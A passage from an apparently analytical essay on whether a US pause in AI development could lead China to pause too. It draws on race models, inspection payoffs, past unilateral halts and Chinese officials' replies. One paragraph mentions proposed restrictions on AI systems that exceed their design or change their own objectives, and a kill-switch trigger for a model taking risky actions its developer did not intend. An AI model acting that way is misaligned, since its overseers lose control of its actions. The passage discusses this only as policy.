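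Safety research also helps here. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising the speed of safety from 0.5 to 0.75 would halve both cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5. The hazard would then exceed the upper cutoff, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium. However, restraint has to begin before capability is too far above the threshold. If safety is far behind, the leader keeps racing even in the restrained equilibrium, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much profit and would be dangerous anyway.

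Fudenberg and Koh model firms that want profits, not governments, though they think their results might also apply to the US and China. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would lose more in a disaster than a firm would, which favours restraint, but one that valued military superiority would have more to gain from a lead. The model also assumes that the two firms agree on how large the hazard is. If Washington thought it was in the high range and Beijing thought it was in the low range, Washington might stop for good reasons while Beijing carried on for reasons it believed were good. Evidence about the hazard might resolve that disagreement, but a signal of sincerity wouldn't.

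Secrecy makes restraint harder. In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. If working safely were half as fast as racing, a firm that secretly raced for six months would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival could respond. In part of the middle range, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough, though at a high enough hazard it lasts whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, follow their internal work. Governments would need a similar arrangement, but would probably find it harder to let a rival's inspectors in.

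### What a joint pause would gain

In Gan's simulations, where countries continue safety research during a pause, it makes little difference whether the trailing country joins a pause that lasts only a year. The chance of catastrophe is 27% if both countries pause for twelve months and 29% if the leader pauses alone. A trailing country that kept racing would only just catch up by the end of the twelve months, and the leader would pull ahead again when it restarted.

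The advantage comes from being able to pause for longer than a lone leader could. After 24 months the risk is 7%, and after 36 months it is 2.3%. A fourth year lowers it only to 1.5%, while people wait another year for any benefits from the technology.

These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If the follower instead completes its programme later, the risk is 79% with a 24-month joint pause, compared with 99% in a race. To be safe, the leader would need the follower to adopt better safety methods as well as pause.

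Even a small chance that another country follows can lower the expected risk. Suppose the US halts for twelve months, and there is a 20% chance that China joins in and both extend the pause to 24 months. On the more hopeful assumption, the expected risk is 0.8 × 29% + 0.2 × 7%, or about 25%, which is a little over four percentage points lower than if China had no chance of joining. If the follower runs to completion, the reduction is three points, from 94% to 91%. Neither reduction would justify a halt that would be harmful if China didn't join, unless the harm was small.

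If a suspension covers use rather than development, other countries' participation matters because it closes services that Americans could switch to. If 60% of American use would move abroad, and three quarters of that would go to Chinese services, a Chinese suspension could cut the leakage rate from 60% to 15%, provided those users stopped using AI instead of switching to a third country's services or a downloaded model. The Chinese government would also have to be willing to close services that had just gained millions of customers.

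### Keeping a joint pause in place

A country that joins a pause might secretly break it. Gan treats this as a game between two governments and gives each an invented payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and gets away with it. If the other side catches it in time, both go back to racing. With a 32% chance of being caught, cheating has an expected payoff of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping to the deal. Inspectors therefore don't need to be nearly certain of finding a violation to remove the incentive to cheat. But at 32%, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

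Inspection gets harder as the pause goes on. A follower that broke the agreement at the start would need twelve months to reach the leader's frozen position. Because both countries keep adding chips, that falls to about 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors then have less time to catch a violation, so they need to look harder, which costs more. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the cost exceeds what the pause is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the first day. If both countries also carried out the same safety research and could verify it, the pause could last about 25 months at the original cost.

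Gan made up the payoffs and the inspection costs, so the 19-month figure isn't a forecast. The finding that chip growth shortens the time available is more believable. That is a problem for long pauses such as the one the AI Futures Project hopes for, in which the US and China would agree in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. A cap on new chips would help by limiting that growth.

Good inspection doesn't guarantee an agreement either. In Gan's game, it remains an equilibrium for both countries to race even when both would be better off pausing. This is one reason MIRI wants a treaty with enforcement and not just an example for others to follow.

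### Four earlier halts

Governments have stopped dangerous things alone before, and others sometimes followed.

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. Other countries publicly followed by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, and the Soviet Union was among the first to sign. It then expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager at Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had stopped. The treaty provided no inspections that could have shown them otherwise. The renunciation was also a small sacrifice for the US, which had nuclear weapons and whose generals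 saw little use for germs, so it gave Moscow weaker evidence of American intentions than a larger sacrifice would have.

The 1991 nuclear withdrawals went much better. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the US would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas land bases and from its ships, and he asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. There was no treaty or inspection, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised, but both sides removed thousands of weapons from service. The two leaders already trusted each other to a degree, after several years of the gestures Kydd describes. After a coup nearly toppled Gorbachev in August, both also feared that warheads would be scattered across a collapsing country. Both sides kept large long-range arsenals, so neither was defenceless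 if the other cheated.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest case of governments following evidence. A second MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union on 12 March, and the US, where Boeing builds it, on 13 March. The American regulator had said on 12 March that it saw no basis for a grounding, but it reversed its position after satellite data suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in similar ways. Regulators could all see the crashes, every country flew the same aircraft, airlines had others to use in the meantime, and no country gained a military advantage by letting the MAX keep flying.

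In January 2026, Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. The Philippines joined them within a week. The larger markets of Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations but didn't block it. Under this pressure, xAI restricted the images Grok would make, and the three countries restored access within about a month. All three imported their AI, so they lost little by blocking Grok, and they were asking for a fix that xAI could make quickly.

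An American use suspension after a public accident would be fairly similar to the 737 MAX grounding, especially if it covered systems that other countries also used and came with evidence they could check. A development suspension looks more like the renunciation of biological weapons, because the work is easy to hide and a country that cheats could gain a strategic advantage. The 1991 nuclear withdrawals suggest that rivals can still match each other quickly under those conditions, but those two governments had spent years preparing for such steps, and the US and China haven't.

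### China's replies

In his September essay, Dario Amodei called for both an AI slowdown and tighter limits on selling chips to China. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...", Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). A Global Times editorial described it as a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to hold China back in the meantime.

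That is largely an objection to the chip controls, so it remains unclear how Beijing would respond to a halt without them. The foreign ministry's reply also focused on Amodei's request for chip restrictions, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

Other Chinese objections would remain even without chip controls. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said Chinese developers can't yet perceive the risks American ones describe and should speed up. 凤凰网's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), a Chinese report of his views, adds that he expects Chinese developers to reach the same judgement as the Americans once their models are as advanced. Huawei sells AI chips, so it profits if they speed up. But if American developers really have seen risks that Chinese ones haven't, American companies could show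 Chinese researchers their evidence now, rather than wait for China to discover the danger by itself, when its models would be dangerous too.

The most detailed reply came at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." The South China Morning Post reported his remarks, and International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) repeats them. Gong Ke, another senior adviser, thought the pace should depend on evidence and the market, and he wanted strict safety rules for AI like those airlines follow, according to Faisal.

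According to Faisal, Gao would still restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. This is close to the trigger in the American kill switch bill, which is a model taking a risky action its developer didn't intend. China might therefore find it easier to match a suspension of particular systems that had got out of control than a general halt in development. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, said a difficulty with any such rule is that companies might not know in advance when a model would go beyond the limits they had set.

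Others in China are more worried. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first in an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), which carried the words "Better slow than sorry". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements, including one from April 2025 by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who wanted China and the US to build trust so they could deal with AI's existential risks. In September she pointed out to the Global Times that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These two views are compatible, and such people might be more receptive to a proposal from the US government than to one from Anthropic. However, none of them speaks for Beijing, and China Daily noted that Zeng's opinions were not necessarily its own.

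China has signed international statements on AI safety, including the Bletchley Declaration, but in July it also launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization without the US, Britain or the EU. In *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026), Euronews found little sign that China would join a Western effort to slow down. Expectations rose before a summit between Trump and Xi, which *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) said was anticipated for 24 September. The incident-warning channel that the two governments had agreed on by November could carry evidence that might persuade China to slow down, but it doesn't commit either country to do so.

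### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

Lifland's plan to pause first and negotiate afterwards is meant partly to "signal seriousness to China". Bessent thinks China wouldn't pause. Both men are predicting how China would respond to a US halt, which no government has yet faced. China's public replies so far have been to essays by company executives who want the US to stay ahead.

Those replies still give some reason to doubt that a pause alone would be enough. If Chinese leaders think the danger is small, they could believe the US was sincere and still see no reason to stop. Lifland's plan would be stronger if the US handed over evidence on the day it paused, invited inspectors, and said which restrictions on China it would lift in return for a matching pause. Offering to relax chip controls is risky because those controls help keep the US ahead while it waits. Making the offer take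 effect only after inspectors confirmed the Chinese pause would reduce that risk.

Kydd's theory also suggests starting with a smaller step. The US could stop the largest training runs for three months and ask China to do the same. If China refused, the US could restart with most of its lead intact. If China agreed, both governments would have some reason to trust each other with a longer pause. Lifland would probably answer that there isn't time for small steps, and he may be right if dangerous systems are only a year or two away. A three-month pause is also a weaker signal, because a government that wanted to dominate could accept that short a delay too.

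Timing would be tight in either case. Gorbachev took eight days to answer Bush, but more than two years passed between Nixon's announcement and the treaty on biological weapons. If China needed only seven to twelve months to catch up, the US couldn't wait two years for a reply. Before pausing, it would have to decide how much of its lead it was willing to lose while waiting. It should probably tell Beijing that limit, since a rival that expects the US to wait indefinitely has little reason to answer before it has caught up.
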